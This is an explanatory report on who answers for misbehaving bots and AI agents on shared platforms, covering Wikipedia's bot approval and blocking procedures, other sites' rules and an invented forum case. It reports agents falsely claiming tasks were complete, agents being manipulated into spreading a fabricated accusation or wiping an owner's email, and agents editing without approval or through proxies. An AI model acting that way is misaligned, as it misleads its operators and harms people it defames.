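# Who Is Accountable When an Autonomous Bot Misbehaves on a Shared Platform

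## Who stands behind a bot on a shared platform?

A bot is an account or program that acts automatically online, using a fixed script or AI. Bots edit encyclopedia articles, answer questions on forums and submit changes to software projects. The platform is the site or service where a bot acts alongside other users, together with the body that runs that site or service. The operator, commonly called the bot's owner, is the person or organisation that sets the bot running and can stop it. Other users often do not know who set a bot running, so when it does damage, they have to work out whom to ask, and the operator is only one of several candidates.

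### Scripts and agents

Older bots run on scripts, which apply rules that a programmer wrote and produce the same action every time they get the same input. Wikipedia has used such bots since its early years. WIRED's *Internet Bots Fight Each Other Because They're All Too Human* (2017) reported that the English edition had about 300 active bots and about 30,000 active human editors, and quoted a researcher's estimate that bots made 10 to 50 per cent of all edits, depending on the language. Two of these bots, Scepbot and RussBot, tidied up redirects, the links that forward a reader from one article title to another. Over three years Scepbot reverted RussBot 1,031 times and RussBot reverted Scepbot 906 times, because they followed different naming conventions. A scientist at the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, disputed that the bots were fighting, since one may simply have been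 tidying up after the other. Either way, someone who read the two scripts could have found the rule behind each edit.

An AI agent is a bot in which a language model chooses the steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, lists four features: the software keeps its state between interactions, makes plans of several steps, calls outside tools, and acts without a human approving each step. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, has similar criteria for inclusion: a product had to make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, have write access to a computer, and cope with vague requests. An agent's operator therefore sets a goal but does not write the individual posts. To find out why a particular sentence appeared on a forum, somebody needs the record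 of that run, because the code alone will not show it.

OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own machines, is an example of how an agent runs. The operator keeps plain-text files that contain operating instructions, a persona with its tone and limits, and a profile of the user. OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* explains that the software inserts these files into the model's prompt when a session begins. The software sends the prompt to a language model, usually one hosted by a model provider, the company that runs the model on its servers and keeps the account records of the agent's calls to it. The model returns either text or a request to use a tool, such as running a command or editing a file. The software carries out the request, returns the result to the model, and repeats this until the model makes no more requests. To post on a forum, the agent needs an account there,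 as a person does. It also needs a trigger, which can be a message or a timer. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes a "Proactive check" that setup switches on and that normally runs every 30 minutes without a prompt from anyone.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to make OpenClaw agents fail. The agents had email, chat accounts and command-line access. They could also rewrite their own instruction files, so the instructions in force may not be the ones the operator wrote. The agents acted unprompted much less than one might expect. Humans started most of their actions, and scheduled timers often failed to fire. OpenClaw has since rebuilt its scheduling, and newer models may behave differently, but a claim that a bot "did it by itself" still needs checking against the record.

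### What goes wrong

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, separate harm that an operator intends from harm that a well-meaning operator causes through a bad goal, a bad setting or a hijacked agent. That distinction matters later for blame and for tracing. For the people on the receiving end it is more useful to sort by what the bot did:

- Faulty mass edits. One wrong rule or instruction repeats itself over hundreds or thousands of pages before anybody notices.
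- Unwanted contributions, meaning text or code that nobody asked for and that volunteers then have to review. Each item may be harmless. The reviewing is the cost. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reported that the site's editors had barred text generated by language models from new and existing articles, with an exception for editors polishing their own prose. The editor who proposed the rule cited growing problems with both people and agents.
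- Attacks on people, such as false accusations and harassment. Chocron and colleagues imagine a customer-retention agent that discovers that guilt-laden messages reduce cancellations, and keeps escalating.
- Deception about identity. The mild form is silence about being automated. The stronger forms are a human persona, an invented or borrowed human identity under which the bot acts, and the sockpuppet, one of several accounts that the same party secretly runs as if they were independent people. For 21 of the 30 products in their index, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling others by default that they are dealing with an AI.
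- Overload of servers. A badly configured price-monitoring agent can swamp the service it checks without posting a word.

An incident can be of more than one kind. For example, a smear that a bot posts under an invented human name is both an attack and a deception.

### Who can see what, and who can stop what

Besides the operator and the platform, four other parties are involved in most incidents. Volunteer moderators police many sites day to day, with limited powers. The model provider supplies the text that the agent acts on. The maker of the agent software wrote the loop around the model and chose its default settings. The injured user is whoever the bot harmed, and may not have an account on the platform.

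| Party | Can see | Can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Instructions, tools, schedule, the record of each run | The agent, everywhere it acts |
| Platform | The account's posts, sign-up details, network traffic | The account, on this platform only |
| Volunteer moderators | Posts and complaints, seldom sign-up details | Single posts, and on many sites the account |
| Model provider | Text entering and leaving the model, with time and account | The agent's access to that provider's models |
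| Maker of the agent software | Almost nothing if the agent runs on the operator's machine, a good deal if the maker hosts it | A hosted agent; otherwise only the defaults of later versions |
| Injured user | The harmful act and its effects | Nothing directly |

Chocron and colleagues point out that once a model provider identifies the account behind an agent, it can warn the operator, slow the agent down, or suspend or end its access. But the provider doesn't see what the agent does with the model's text, while the platform sees what the agent does but not which account paid for the model. Some agents have no model provider because the operator runs the model on their own hardware. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* notes that OpenClaw works just as well this way.

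The table also makes the parties look more neatly divided than they are. OpenAI builds the model and the agent software behind ChatGPT Agent and also runs the service, so three of the rows describe one company and its customer. With HubSpot's agent builder, OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot supplies the software, and a business customer configures the agent. Staufer and colleagues observe that neither HubSpot nor the customer fully controls or can inspect what the other contributed.

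Even the operator may not be able to stop an agent. In the same index, 20 of the 30 products have a documented way to pause or stop the agent, while four that act autonomously have none. The index relied on public documents, so some products may have stop controls that aren't publicly documented. On some business platforms, operators can only stop every agent at once. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports that practitioners in large organisations fear agents "tasking themselves indefinitely" with no clear human owner ready to switch them off.

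### Four duties

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) gives the standard definition of accountability in political science. It describes a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a body that can ask questions and reach a verdict, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, because without it the actor is only volunteering information.

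Bovens wrote about European officials, whose conduct is judged after the fact. A bot may still be posting while people argue about its first post, and that post stays up until someone removes it. So on a shared platform it makes sense to split accountability into four duties: to explain what the bot did, to stop it, to repair the damage, and to bear the sanction.

The bot itself can't reliably fulfill any of these duties. It can produce an apology on request, but the apology may be false. In several of the tests by Shapira and colleagues, agents reported that a task was complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. One agent announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding but kept replying. A useful explanation comes from a person with access to the logs.

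People dispute who is accountable when a bot misbehaves, because each party can usually blame another. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) calls this the problem of many hands and describes three other barriers to accountability: people dismiss errors as "bugs", they blame the computer, and companies own systems without being liable for them. When an agent in the study by Shapira and colleagues wiped out its owner's email setup at a stranger's request, there were four parties to blame: the stranger, the owner who had set no access controls, the developers who had allowed unrestricted commands, and the provider whose training had left the model so easy to persuade.

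Most proposals start by assigning responsibility to the operator. According to *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, regulators want whoever deployed the agent to be responsible, not the model's vendor. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by treating each component as responsible for what it accepts from the previous one, so the software that receives a model's recommendation is responsible for acting on it. This relieves the model provider of much of the responsibility, but leaves open whether the operator or the software's maker should be responsible for the software.

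*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes a more detailed division of responsibility, though courts don't have to follow it. The company that provides the agent would be responsible for missing logs, for actions outside the agent's remit and for ignoring a withdrawal of permission. The platform would be responsible for negligent basic security, and the account holder for fraudulent instructions or for knowingly overriding a warning. The advantage of this division is that each duty falls to a party that could perform it, which a rule that simply makes "the operator" responsible does not guarantee.

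### One night on a hobby forum

An invented case shows how the duties differ. A retired engineer runs an OpenClaw agent that answers questions on a small forum for collectors of old radios. The account's profile labels it as automated but does not name him. Just after two in the morning, the agent's half-hourly check starts a run. The agent reads a buyer's complaint about a late parcel and posts a reply falsely accusing the seller, who trades under her own name, of dealing in stolen sets. Nobody told the agent to write this, and the engineer is asleep.

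In the first hour, the seller can save a copy of the post with its time and address, and report it. Arguing with the agent won't help. A volunteer moderator in another time zone can hide the post and block the account. Blocking the account matters more than hiding the post, because the agent is due to check the forum again at half past two. But the block works only on the forum, so if the agent also has an email account, it can still write to people.

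Shapira and colleagues tested something close to this. A researcher posed as an agent's owner, gave it a fabricated accusation against a named person and told it to spread the accusation. The agent emailed its entire contact list, and within minutes recipients were asking what was going on. It also tried to publish the story on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and failed only because the network had temporarily suspended its account for an unrelated reason. The test shows that blocking an agent on one platform does little to stop it from using other channels. It isn't evidence that agents invent accusations unprompted, because this agent was following instructions.

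Nobody else can do much in that hour. The model provider could block the agent's access to the model, but it has received no complaint, and the accusation looks like any other text in its traffic. The maker of OpenClaw has no way to shut down a program on the engineer's computer.

By morning the forum's administrator has written to the engineer's sign-up address, which the moderator could not see. As the agent's operator, the engineer can now disable the scheduled check with one command or restrict it to hours when he is awake. OpenClaw documents both options. He can also open the session history, which OpenClaw stores on his own machine, to find out what the agent had read and which instructions were in force. He ought to copy that history before he changes anything. Then he can explain himself to the seller and retract the accusation under his own name. He needs the administrator's help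 with the retraction, since only the forum can put a correction where the post stood and alert the members who read it overnight.

Over the following month, the parties consider sanctions. The forum can ban the engineer, or let him back on condition that a person reads each post first. Some platforms set such conditions in advance. Wikipedia's bot policy, for example, requires approval and a separate account. If someone sends the model provider the text and the times, it can look for the run in its logs and warn the engineer or close his account. The maker of the software can change a default, but that only helps other forums later. The seller can look for copies of the accusation elsewhere and ask a lawyer about liability, which a court can enforce.

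Now suppose the engineer signed up with a throwaway email address that he never reads. The moderator still blocks the account, and the administrator still posts a correction. But the explanation is on a computer whose owner nobody on the forum can identify, and the engineer can replace the blocked account in five minutes.

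## What do platform rules demand of a bot's operator?

English Wikipedia tries to keep bot operators reachable by requiring them to make themselves known before their bots start editing. Its bot rules are among the most detailed of any large site, and they began as a response to one bot that created too many articles too quickly.

### Rambot and the first rules

In October 2002 a bot called rambot began writing Wikipedia articles about American cities and towns. It inserted basic facts, such as location and population, from online US government data into a simple template. According to reframe[Tech], a project of the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, rambot created over 30,000 articles at a time when the English edition had 50,000. Faulty data spoiled more than 2,000 of them, and human editors had to deal with the errors. The bot also flooded Recent Changes, the public log editors use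 to watch each other's work, so they struggled to see what else was happening on the site.

Many editors wanted to stop using bots, at least for a time. The community eventually decided to keep them, as long as they met strict requirements.

A bot can meet such requirements and still annoy people. In 2006 an editor known as Hagerman got approval for a bot that added missing signatures to comments on discussion pages. HagermanBot worked as intended, so testing would not have revealed that some users would resent a program telling them how to sign their own remarks, or that others would question whether a bot should alter a person's comment at all. Hagerman added a way for users to opt out, and later a way to keep the bot off particular pages, which other bot programmers copied.

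### How Wikipedia approves a bot

Suppose an editor wants to use a bot to update a census office's web address in 8,000 Wikipedia articles. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, as worded in May 2024, she needs good standing and experience with this kind of work. She registers a separate account for the bot, whose name should refer to its task or to her username. The name usually ends in "Bot" so that anyone reading the page history can tell that a program made the edit. The bot's user page must prominently identify her main account.

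Wikipedia's bot policy doesn't require the operator's legal name. Many Wikipedians use pseudonyms, so other editors may have only the operator's account, with its track record and a page for complaints. That is usually enough to get a broken bot fixed, but it is much less useful to an outsider who wants to sue the operator.

Next she files a public request for approval. She describes exactly what the bot will do, whether it runs by itself or with her help, and how often and how fast it runs. She also links to discussions in which other editors supported the change. She must show that the bot is harmless and useful, that it doesn't waste server resources, and that it leaves informative edit summaries. She doesn't have to publish the source code. The requirements are stricter for bots with administrator powers, such as deleting pages. Their operators must already be administrators, and must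 show the code to any administrator or member of the Bot Approvals Group who asks.

The Bot Approvals Group is made up of community-approved volunteers with technical experience. A member typically authorises a short trial and sets its limits. The operator checks the bot's work and repairs any mistakes, and the bot runs slowly enough for others to check the edits too. If something goes wrong, the group can extend the trial. It can also skip the trial for a simple, uncontroversial task, especially when it trusts the operator, or reject a hopeless request immediately.

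After approval, a bureaucrat (an editor who can assign certain account rights) gives the account a "bot" flag. The flag lifts some technical limits and hides the bot's edits from the default view of Recent Changes, which prevents a repeat of rambot's flood. But fewer people then see each edit, so an error that the trial missed can spread further. To reduce this risk, bots by convention make no more than twenty edits a minute without explicit permission. At that rate, the 8,000 articles would take nearly seven hours.

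Approval covers only the task in the request. The operator can fix a bug or make a small improvement, but she will usually need a new approval if she later wants the bot to sort articles into categories. An editor called Headbomb compares the system to a driving licence, which doesn't give the holder the right to harm people.

On Wikipedia, a bot's operator is responsible for the bot for as long as it runs. If it breaks something, she has to repair the damage, even if she has given other people a way to control it. She also has to answer questions promptly and civilly, and she shouldn't do this from the bot's account. People must be able to discuss the bot with her on Wikipedia, because an outside site may require registration and email may reveal who the complainant is. If both the bot and its operator are inactive for two years, the bot's approval expires.

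Wikipedia's Approvals Group can revoke permission for a bot's task, but it has no authority over the operator's behaviour. Complaints about the operator go through the ordinary dispute process, and administrators can block the bot. This separation makes sense because someone who can judge whether a script works isn't necessarily the right person to judge whether its author has behaved badly.

The policy generally rules out unsupervised changes that depend on context, including spelling and grammar corrections. Exceptions are possible if the operator can show there will be no false positives, or if the community agrees to tolerate some, as it does for bots that undo vandalism. An AI agent that writes or rewrites prose almost always makes context-sensitive changes, so even an operator who followed the whole procedure would struggle to get one approved. Large-scale page creation also needs approval.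 Editors never agreed on a definition of "large-scale", although nobody opposed a suggestion of anything over 25 or 50 pages.

### What other platforms require

Most large platforms require little of an operator before a bot starts running. They tie the bot to an account or a developer and deal with problems afterwards. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, allows a "machine account" for automated tasks. A human must register the account, accept the terms on its behalf and provide a valid email address. Several people may direct the account, but its owner is responsible for what it does.

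Discord, a chat service, requires bots to use a special type of account and forbids people to automate ordinary user accounts. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, an agent can register itself, and a person then claims it by posting a verification message on X. The table compares the platforms' rules as of early 2026. The companies revise their terms often, so operators should check the current version.

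| Platform | Is a bot allowed? | Must it be approved? | Must the operator be named? | Who answers for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | Yes, for specified tasks | Yes, normally for each task and after a trial | Yes, by Wikipedia account | The operator |
| GitHub | Yes, on an account that a human registers | Not by GitHub; each project decides what to accept | To GitHub, by email address | The account's owner |
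| Reddit | Yes | Yes, for access to Reddit's programming interface | To Reddit, not to other users | The developer |
| Discord | Yes, on a bot account | A server's managers must let it in; Discord verifies bots that spread widely | To Discord, when it verifies the bot | The developer |
| X | Yes, within its automation rules | Developers must register to use the programming interface | Yes, for bots that use that interface | The account holder |
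| Moltbook | Yes, the site is for agents | No, but an owner must claim the agent | By X account | The owner who claimed it |

Every platform in the table holds someone responsible for the bot. On Wikipedia, other users examine the bot's task more closely before it runs. GitHub requires that a human set up the account, but has no procedure for reviewing whether the account should make its next 8,000 changes. Such a review would be hard to organise on a site with so many unrelated projects.

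The usefulness of a named owner also depends on how the platform verifies that person. Checking an email address shows that someone could receive a message on the day of registration, and checking an X account shows that someone controlled that account. Neither check guarantees that the person will reply if the bot starts insulting people six months later.

### Why an agent slips past rules written for scripts

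Wikipedia's bot policy lists three concerns: bots can edit much faster than people, each edit gets less scrutiny, and a malfunction can cause severe disruption. Its remedies suit a program like the one that updates web addresses, which is fast enough to stand out, has one job that its operator can describe in advance, and has an operator who reads her messages. An AI agent may have none of these features.

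An agent can operate without editing faster than a person. In March 2026, an agent called TomWikiAssist edited Wikipedia at roughly human speed. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that the volunteers who review new articles noticed it because its writing looked AI-generated. Some editors argued that an existing rule against "bot-like editing" already covered agents. Others replied that an agent can be a problem without editing quickly or making many edits.

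The bot-like editing rule covers high-speed or large-scale editing that goes against consensus or contains errors an attentive person would have avoided, whether or not the editor is using a program. It doesn't cover an agent that adds two plausible paragraphs a day, even if one of them cites a book that doesn't exist.

Wikipedia's bot policy covers fully automated editing at any speed and requires a bot to have approval before it edits articles. International Business Times UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) reports that TomWikiAssist had not applied for approval and that the block cited this. The agent had therefore broken an existing rule, but Wikipedia had no reliable way of finding out that an agent was editing. The Wikipedian is right in that sense when it concludes that nothing in the existing framework was designed to catch an account like this.

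An agent's task would also be hard to describe well enough for reviewers to approve it. An operator could write "improve articles about AI safety" on the request, but that gives reviewers almost nothing to compare the trial edits with. Trials also reveal less about agents than about scripts. A script that handles fifty web addresses correctly will probably handle the next one, but an agent that writes fifty good paragraphs may invent a source in the next. The model provider may also replace the model, and some agents can rewrite their own instructions. The policy distinguishes small fixes from new tasks, and it isn't obvious which a new model would be.

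The rule against using the bot's account to answer complaints matters much more for agents than it did for scripts, because it's the part of the policy that gets a person to look at the complaint. When a script's talk page goes unanswered, editors can tell that nobody is looking after it, but an agent can write a courteous answer within seconds while its operator is away.

An approval process can't do much about an operator who never applies. On 19 March 2026, editors reported a suspected agent called HermeneuticMind, which was making model-written edits to a range of articles and ignoring warnings. Nobody had registered it as a bot. According to The Wikipedian, it used residential proxies, which hide the origin of traffic by routing it through home internet connections.

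### English Wikipedia restricts the text

English Wikipedia responded mainly by restricting text from language models, whoever submits it. It had already taken a smaller step on 24 November 2025, when a guideline against using models to write new articles from scratch took effect. The guideline, quoted in Willison (2025), did not say how editors could use models on existing articles. Adair reports that many editors regarded the guideline as a placeholder.

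Editors accepted a broader version on 20 March 2026. By then, more and more reports to administrators concerned language models, and editors "were being overwhelmed", according to an editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The new guideline also bars editors from using a model to rewrite existing articles. Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI-generated articles* gives the vote as 40 to 2, while other press reports give 44 to 2. Adair writes only that more than 40 editors took part and that support was overwhelming. The discrepancy doesn't affect the result, but a few dozen people is a small group to set a rule for a site this size.

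Translation is exempt, and so is light editing of one's own writing, though the editing exemption narrowed within days. On 22 March, Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models let editors use a model to suggest "refinements" to their own text. By 27 March, when Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quoted the guideline, "refinements" had become "basic copyedits". In both versions, a human must review the suggestions, and the model may not add content of its own.

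That change closed a fairly large loophole, since almost any rewriting can pass for a refinement. Wikipedia's information page on large language models (June 2026 version) defines basic copyediting as correcting things like spelling, punctuation and capitalisation, plus very minor style changes such as splitting a long sentence. Rephrasing a whole passage counts as rewriting, which the guideline prohibits.

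The information page also says that editors who are certain or nearly certain that a model wrote a passage don't need to find a particular error before they act. Whoever adds or restores the passage has to show that it complies with Wikipedia's rules. This saves volunteers time, because checking ten invented references can take far longer than generating them. However, the page isn't a policy or guideline, and editors can disagree with it openly.

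The guideline is more cautious about punishing people. Some humans write like language models, so style alone isn't enough to justify a sanction. Editors should also consider whether the text complies with the content policies and look at the person's other edits. Removing a suspicious paragraph can therefore be much easier than sanctioning whoever added it.

Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the March guideline, told Adair that an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day" and cause disruption on a larger scale than a human with a chatbot. But the guideline is about prose, and an agent that moves articles between categories or adds maintenance tags may generate no article text. Editors then have to rely on the bot policy. The June information page also relies on that policy. It tells editors not to use language models for "unapproved bot-like editing", or anything close to it, and sets out no separate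 approval process for agents.

Jimmy Wales, who co-founded Wikipedia, took a harder line that month. In AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, he suggested that agents could alert editors to news they might otherwise miss, but said "we would not let it edit directly". This is a reasonable division of work, because an editor can reject a bad tip in a few minutes, before it misinforms readers. His interview remark is not a rule, though, because Wikipedia's editors write the rules.

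A newer technical measure is also aimed mostly at people. Since 24 September 2026, English Wikipedia's visual editor has warned users who paste in text containing metadata from a major AI chatbot. The warning doesn't appear when an agent edits through Wikipedia's programming interface.

### German Wikipedia and Libera.Chat restrict the agent

German Wikipedia had gone further a month before the English edition. In a vote that ended on 15 February 2026, its community decided by 208 to 108 to ban text created or edited with language models, on discussion pages as well as in articles. According to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), several opponents thought such a far-reaching decision should need a two-thirds majority. The proposal got 65.8 per cent, so it would have narrowly failed under that rule.

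The new policy also prohibits AI-powered tools that make edits without a human reviewing each change. This ban applies to agents no matter how slowly they work, or whether they are writing a biography or fixing a category. Editors may still use AI for research, for spelling and grammar, and for translations that they check in full.

Nobody else can see whether an operator reviewed the edits. An operator who approves a hundred edits without reading them leaves the same page history as one who checked the sources. The policy allows permanent blocks for repeat offenders, but only where the evidence is very clear, and tells administrators not to block when in doubt. Critics said during the vote that the ban would be unenforceable without better detection methods. They have a point about operators who lie. The rule is more useful against an operator who admits that the agent was running overnight,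 because claiming the edits were harmless is no longer a defense.

Libera.Chat, a chat network that many open-source projects use, takes a stricter approach. Its *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) records that staff reaffirmed that they should ban agent software that can theoretically "wander", after earlier agents had caused trouble for their own administrators. This test lets staff act on what the software can do before it misbehaves, but it may also exclude agents that would never have bothered anyone. The staff leaned towards requiring a technical marker on bots that send model-written messages, but put off possible policy changes on language models until January 2027.

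### Open-source projects want a human author

On code-hosting sites, individual projects often have stricter rules than the site itself. A contributor usually proposes a change through a pull request, which a maintainer reviews and then accepts or rejects. GitHub's terms may allow a bot's account, but a maintainer still has to read the pull requests it opens.

Ubuntu's server documentation team introduced an AI policy after a steady increase in spam during 2025. Many of the submissions were clearly AI-generated, and nobody appeared to have checked them. Some were blank. Others contained a version of the project's introductory page "polished" by a language model, or would have deleted the folder that holds the project's GitHub settings. The spam arrived through a channel the team had deliberately made easy to use so that readers could report typos.

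A platform can require a person to take responsibility for every contribution. *Add AI policy* (2026), a draft rule for the documents in which developers propose changes to Bitcoin, requires "a human author in the loop". Under such a rule, the author can't easily excuse a problem in a proposal by saying that an agent wrote that part. Wikipedia's approval process, by contrast, examines a bot once and then lets it make thousands of edits.

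This approach also avoids some arguments about definitions. In February 2026, developers of Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, debated a resolution to allow AI-assisted contributions. In *Re: GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026), one developer quotes Russ Allbery's objection that "AI" is a marketing term with almost no meaning left, and agrees that the proposal was premature. A project that permits or bans "AI" has to decide whether a spelling checker counts, a question it can avoid by making contributors answerable for whatever they submit.

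When a contributor uses an agent, the person who reads the rules may not be the one doing the work. A commenter on the Bitcoin draft pointed out that a contributor could read the AI policy and forget to tell the agent about it, and suggested adding an AGENTS.md file, which many projects now use to give instructions to coding agents. This could help a well-meaning operator whose agent reads and follows the file. The file doesn't replace the policy, because it doesn't give the project anyone to hold responsible when the agent ignores it.

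In *How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs?*, Norman (2026) makes the same distinction between rules for humans and instructions for agents, and doubts that either will reach the worst contributors. Norman helps maintain the website of OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-edited map. He had considered being stricter with pull requests that fail the project's automatic tests, but found in the data that most AI-generated pull requests passed them. He added that a written policy only helps people who are willing to be helped.

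Maintainers can still use such a policy to close a bad pull request without a long argument, but they can't recover the time they spent on it. If an agent opens thirty pull requests overnight and each takes ten minutes to assess, the maintainers lose five hours, even if the operator later accepts full responsibility.

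## How can a user stop a misbehaving bot or complain about it?

On English Wikipedia, a complaint about a broken bot goes first to its operator and can then be escalated to people with more power to stop the bot. Anyone can complain, even without an account. The later steps depend on volunteers, so how long they take varies a lot.

### From the stop button to a block on every wiki

Suppose a bot updating a census office's web address in 8,000 articles starts inserting a dead link. If it has made only one or two bad edits, a message to its operator is enough. If it is damaging another article every few seconds, Wikipedia's bot policy recommends trying the stop button first.

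Many bots have a stop button on their user page, though operators don't have to provide one. In one design, the bot checks the text of a particular wiki page and stops if someone has changed it. Users usually don't need special rights to change the page, but the operator can have it protected against pranksters. Some buttons stop only a single task.

SOBotics, a group of programmers who run chat bots on the coding question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, gives similar advice. Its *Dealing with rogue bots* (2018) recommends alerting one of the bot's developers, the chat room's owner or a moderator. It allows disabling the whole bot if that's the quickest fix, but advises people who aren't sure what they are doing to leave it to someone else.

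The second step on Wikipedia is a message on the operator's talk page or the bot's. It should link to a few of the bad edits, explain what is wrong with them, and be civil. *Bot policy/Archive 23* (2008), from Wikipedia's bot policy talk page, records a dispute in which an editor complained that an operator kept deleting his comments from a bot's talk page. Most of those who replied sided with the operator. They considered the comments hostile and thought an operator could clear a bot's talk page just like his own. A complainant therefore has little recourse on that page, but the page history keeps the deleted message as evidence that the operator received it.

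If the bot has no stop button, or the operator doesn't answer and the damage continues, the third step is to post on the administrators' noticeboard, a public page where users can request a block. In an emergency, they can go there immediately. Either way, they must notify the operator of the discussion, which gives the operator a chance to switch the bot off before an administrator has to block it.

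A separate noticeboard handles bots that work as their operators intended but that other editors no longer want. Editors there can re-examine a bot's approval, and the review may lead to revoking the approval, removing the bot flag or attaching new conditions.

The fourth step is a block. Under Wikipedia's blocking policy, administrators can block a malfunctioning or unapproved bot without warning, whereas they should normally give well-meaning people a chance to change their behaviour. No administrator has to act on a request for a block, though. If only one task has gone wrong and the bot allows it, administrators should disable that task and let the others continue. They should lift the block once the operator has repaired the bot or, if it was unapproved, once it gains approval. A block doesn't undo edits, so somebody still has to fix the 8,000 links.

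The last step is for bots that cause trouble on several Wikimedia sites, such as the French and English Wikipedias. Only stewards, volunteers with powers across all these sites, and a few Wikimedia Foundation staff can take it. They have two tools:

- A global block stops the account from editing every Wikimedia site except Meta-Wiki, where the communities coordinate their work. Local administrators can exempt the account on their own site, which helps if a bot works properly there and fails elsewhere. Meta-Wiki's *Global blocks* lists "rogue bots" as a common reason for using one.
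- A global lock stops the account from logging in anywhere. According to Meta-Wiki's *Global locks*, stewards use locks for accounts that only spam or vandalise, and for accounts that someone may have hijacked.

Locking an account used to be the only tool stewards had, and it was hard on anyone they locked by mistake. According to a ticket on Wikimedia Phabricator, the developers' task tracker, these users initially saw no error message. They were logged out and their password stopped working, so they didn't know there was a decision to appeal.

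### Why administrators leave a bot's address alone

When an administrator blocks an ordinary account, Wikipedia's software normally also blocks the internet address that the account last used. This "autoblock" stops the person from logging out and continuing under another name. MediaWiki's *Autoblock* explains that it lasts 24 hours, but the software can set a new one whenever the blocked account tries to edit again. Other people at the same address can't edit either. The software doesn't notify the administrator and keeps the address hidden, so the administrator may not realise that anyone else is affected.

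At a Wikipedia conference in New York in 2009, an editor vandalised the site from an account called "Bad article creation bot", and an administrator who blocked the account accidentally blocked the entire conference.

Bots are especially vulnerable to autoblocks because many run on shared servers that Wikimedia provides to volunteers. An autoblock on the census bot could stop an unrelated bot that removes vandalism. Administrators should therefore switch off the autoblock when they block a broken or unapproved bot. This also lets the operator edit from her own account, which she needs to do to answer questions and repair the damage.

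Wikipedia had already run into this problem with the Toolserver, an earlier shared host. The Signpost's *Technology report* (2010) recorded that administrators could not fully block the Toolserver's addresses because many high-profile bots used them. Editors settled on blocking only edits made without logging in. Limits on failed logins create a similar risk, because one misbehaving bot could prevent other bots on the shared servers from logging in, according to another Wikimedia Phabricator ticket.

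The blocking policy recommends leaving the autoblock on for malicious accounts. The choice is harder with an AI agent on a home computer. The agent probably doesn't share an address with anyone else's bot, so switching off the autoblock mainly benefits its operator. The operator may be a well-meaning person who needs to edit or a troll who wants to open another account, and the administrator often has to decide which before hearing from them.

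### What delay costs

The 2008 talk page also contains a complaint from an editor called Kaldari, who had looked through a watchlist one August morning and found a malfunctioning bot. It had made nearly 1,000 edits in two hours. The number of bad edits in a case like this depends on the bot's speed and on three delays:

bad edits = edits per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to reach someone who can stop the bot + minutes for that person to act)

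Kaldari's bot was making about 8 edits a minute. Kaldari proposed a limit of 5 a minute for a new bot's first 1,000 edits. At that rate, the bot would have made 600 bad edits in the same two hours. The table compares this with Wikipedia's current convention of at most 20 edits a minute, assuming every edit is bad.

| Speed | After two hours | After eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 a minute, Kaldari's proposed limit | 600 | 2,400 |
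| About 8 a minute, the 2008 bot | Nearly 1,000 | Nearly 4,000 |
| 20 a minute, the present convention | 2,400 | 9,600 |

An editor named Carl replied that trials usually stop after 50 or 100 edits. That limit is a much better safeguard than a speed limit, because a bot making 8 edits a minute would stop at 50 edits after about six minutes, even if nobody checked it until the next day. But the limit only applies during the trial. Carl didn't think approved bots needed to run slowly for safety, because editors could quickly undo a bot's mistakes with automated tools.

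A stop button shortens only the delay between someone noticing a misbehaving bot and the bot being stopped. Suppose it took 90 minutes for somebody to notice the 2008 bot, 20 to find an administrator and 10 for the administrator to block it. If the first person to notice had been able to stop the bot immediately, that would have prevented about 250 edits, but the bot would already have made the other 750.

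Unapproved automated edits can go unnoticed for weeks. In October 2023, an editor used scripts to make thousands of changes to discussion pages without approval. The editor who complained estimated that there were 24,000 to 26,000 disputed edits over eight days, according to Wikipedia's bots noticeboard (2024). That averages only about two a minute, so Kaldari's speed limit might not have made a difference. The complaint came on 3 January 2024, ten weeks after the last of these edits.

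Stopping the scripts then took less than two days. An experienced editor called for a block, but another asked the scripts' operator to promise not to make such edits without approval, and the operator agreed. Repairing the damage was much harder. Several editors wanted to reverse the whole batch of edits, while others thought some of the changes were useful. The discussion stopped, and the editors still hadn't decided by mid-April.

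Wikipedia also has fewer people who can block a bot than it used to. The Conversation's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia’s Volunteers* (2026) reports that the English edition has slightly more than 800 administrators, down from almost 1,800 in 2011, and that not all of them are active. Over the same period the encyclopedia kept growing, passing seven million articles in May 2025. Wikipedia's administrators are volunteers elected by other editors, whereas a company could hire more moderators.

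The number of edits an AI agent makes can be a misleading measure of the damage it does. A tool can reverse 1,000 identical link changes in minutes. An agent that adds two plausible paragraphs a day makes only 120 edits in two months, but if each takes half an hour to check, volunteers need 60 hours to check them all. A single post can harm a named person by falsely accusing them.

### GitHub and Reddit

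On GitHub, a user can usually get help fastest from a maintainer of the affected project. Maintainers can close the bot's pull requests and lock conversations. The project's owner can also block the bot's account or temporarily restrict who may comment and contribute. If the bot is an app the owner installed, the owner can suspend or remove it.

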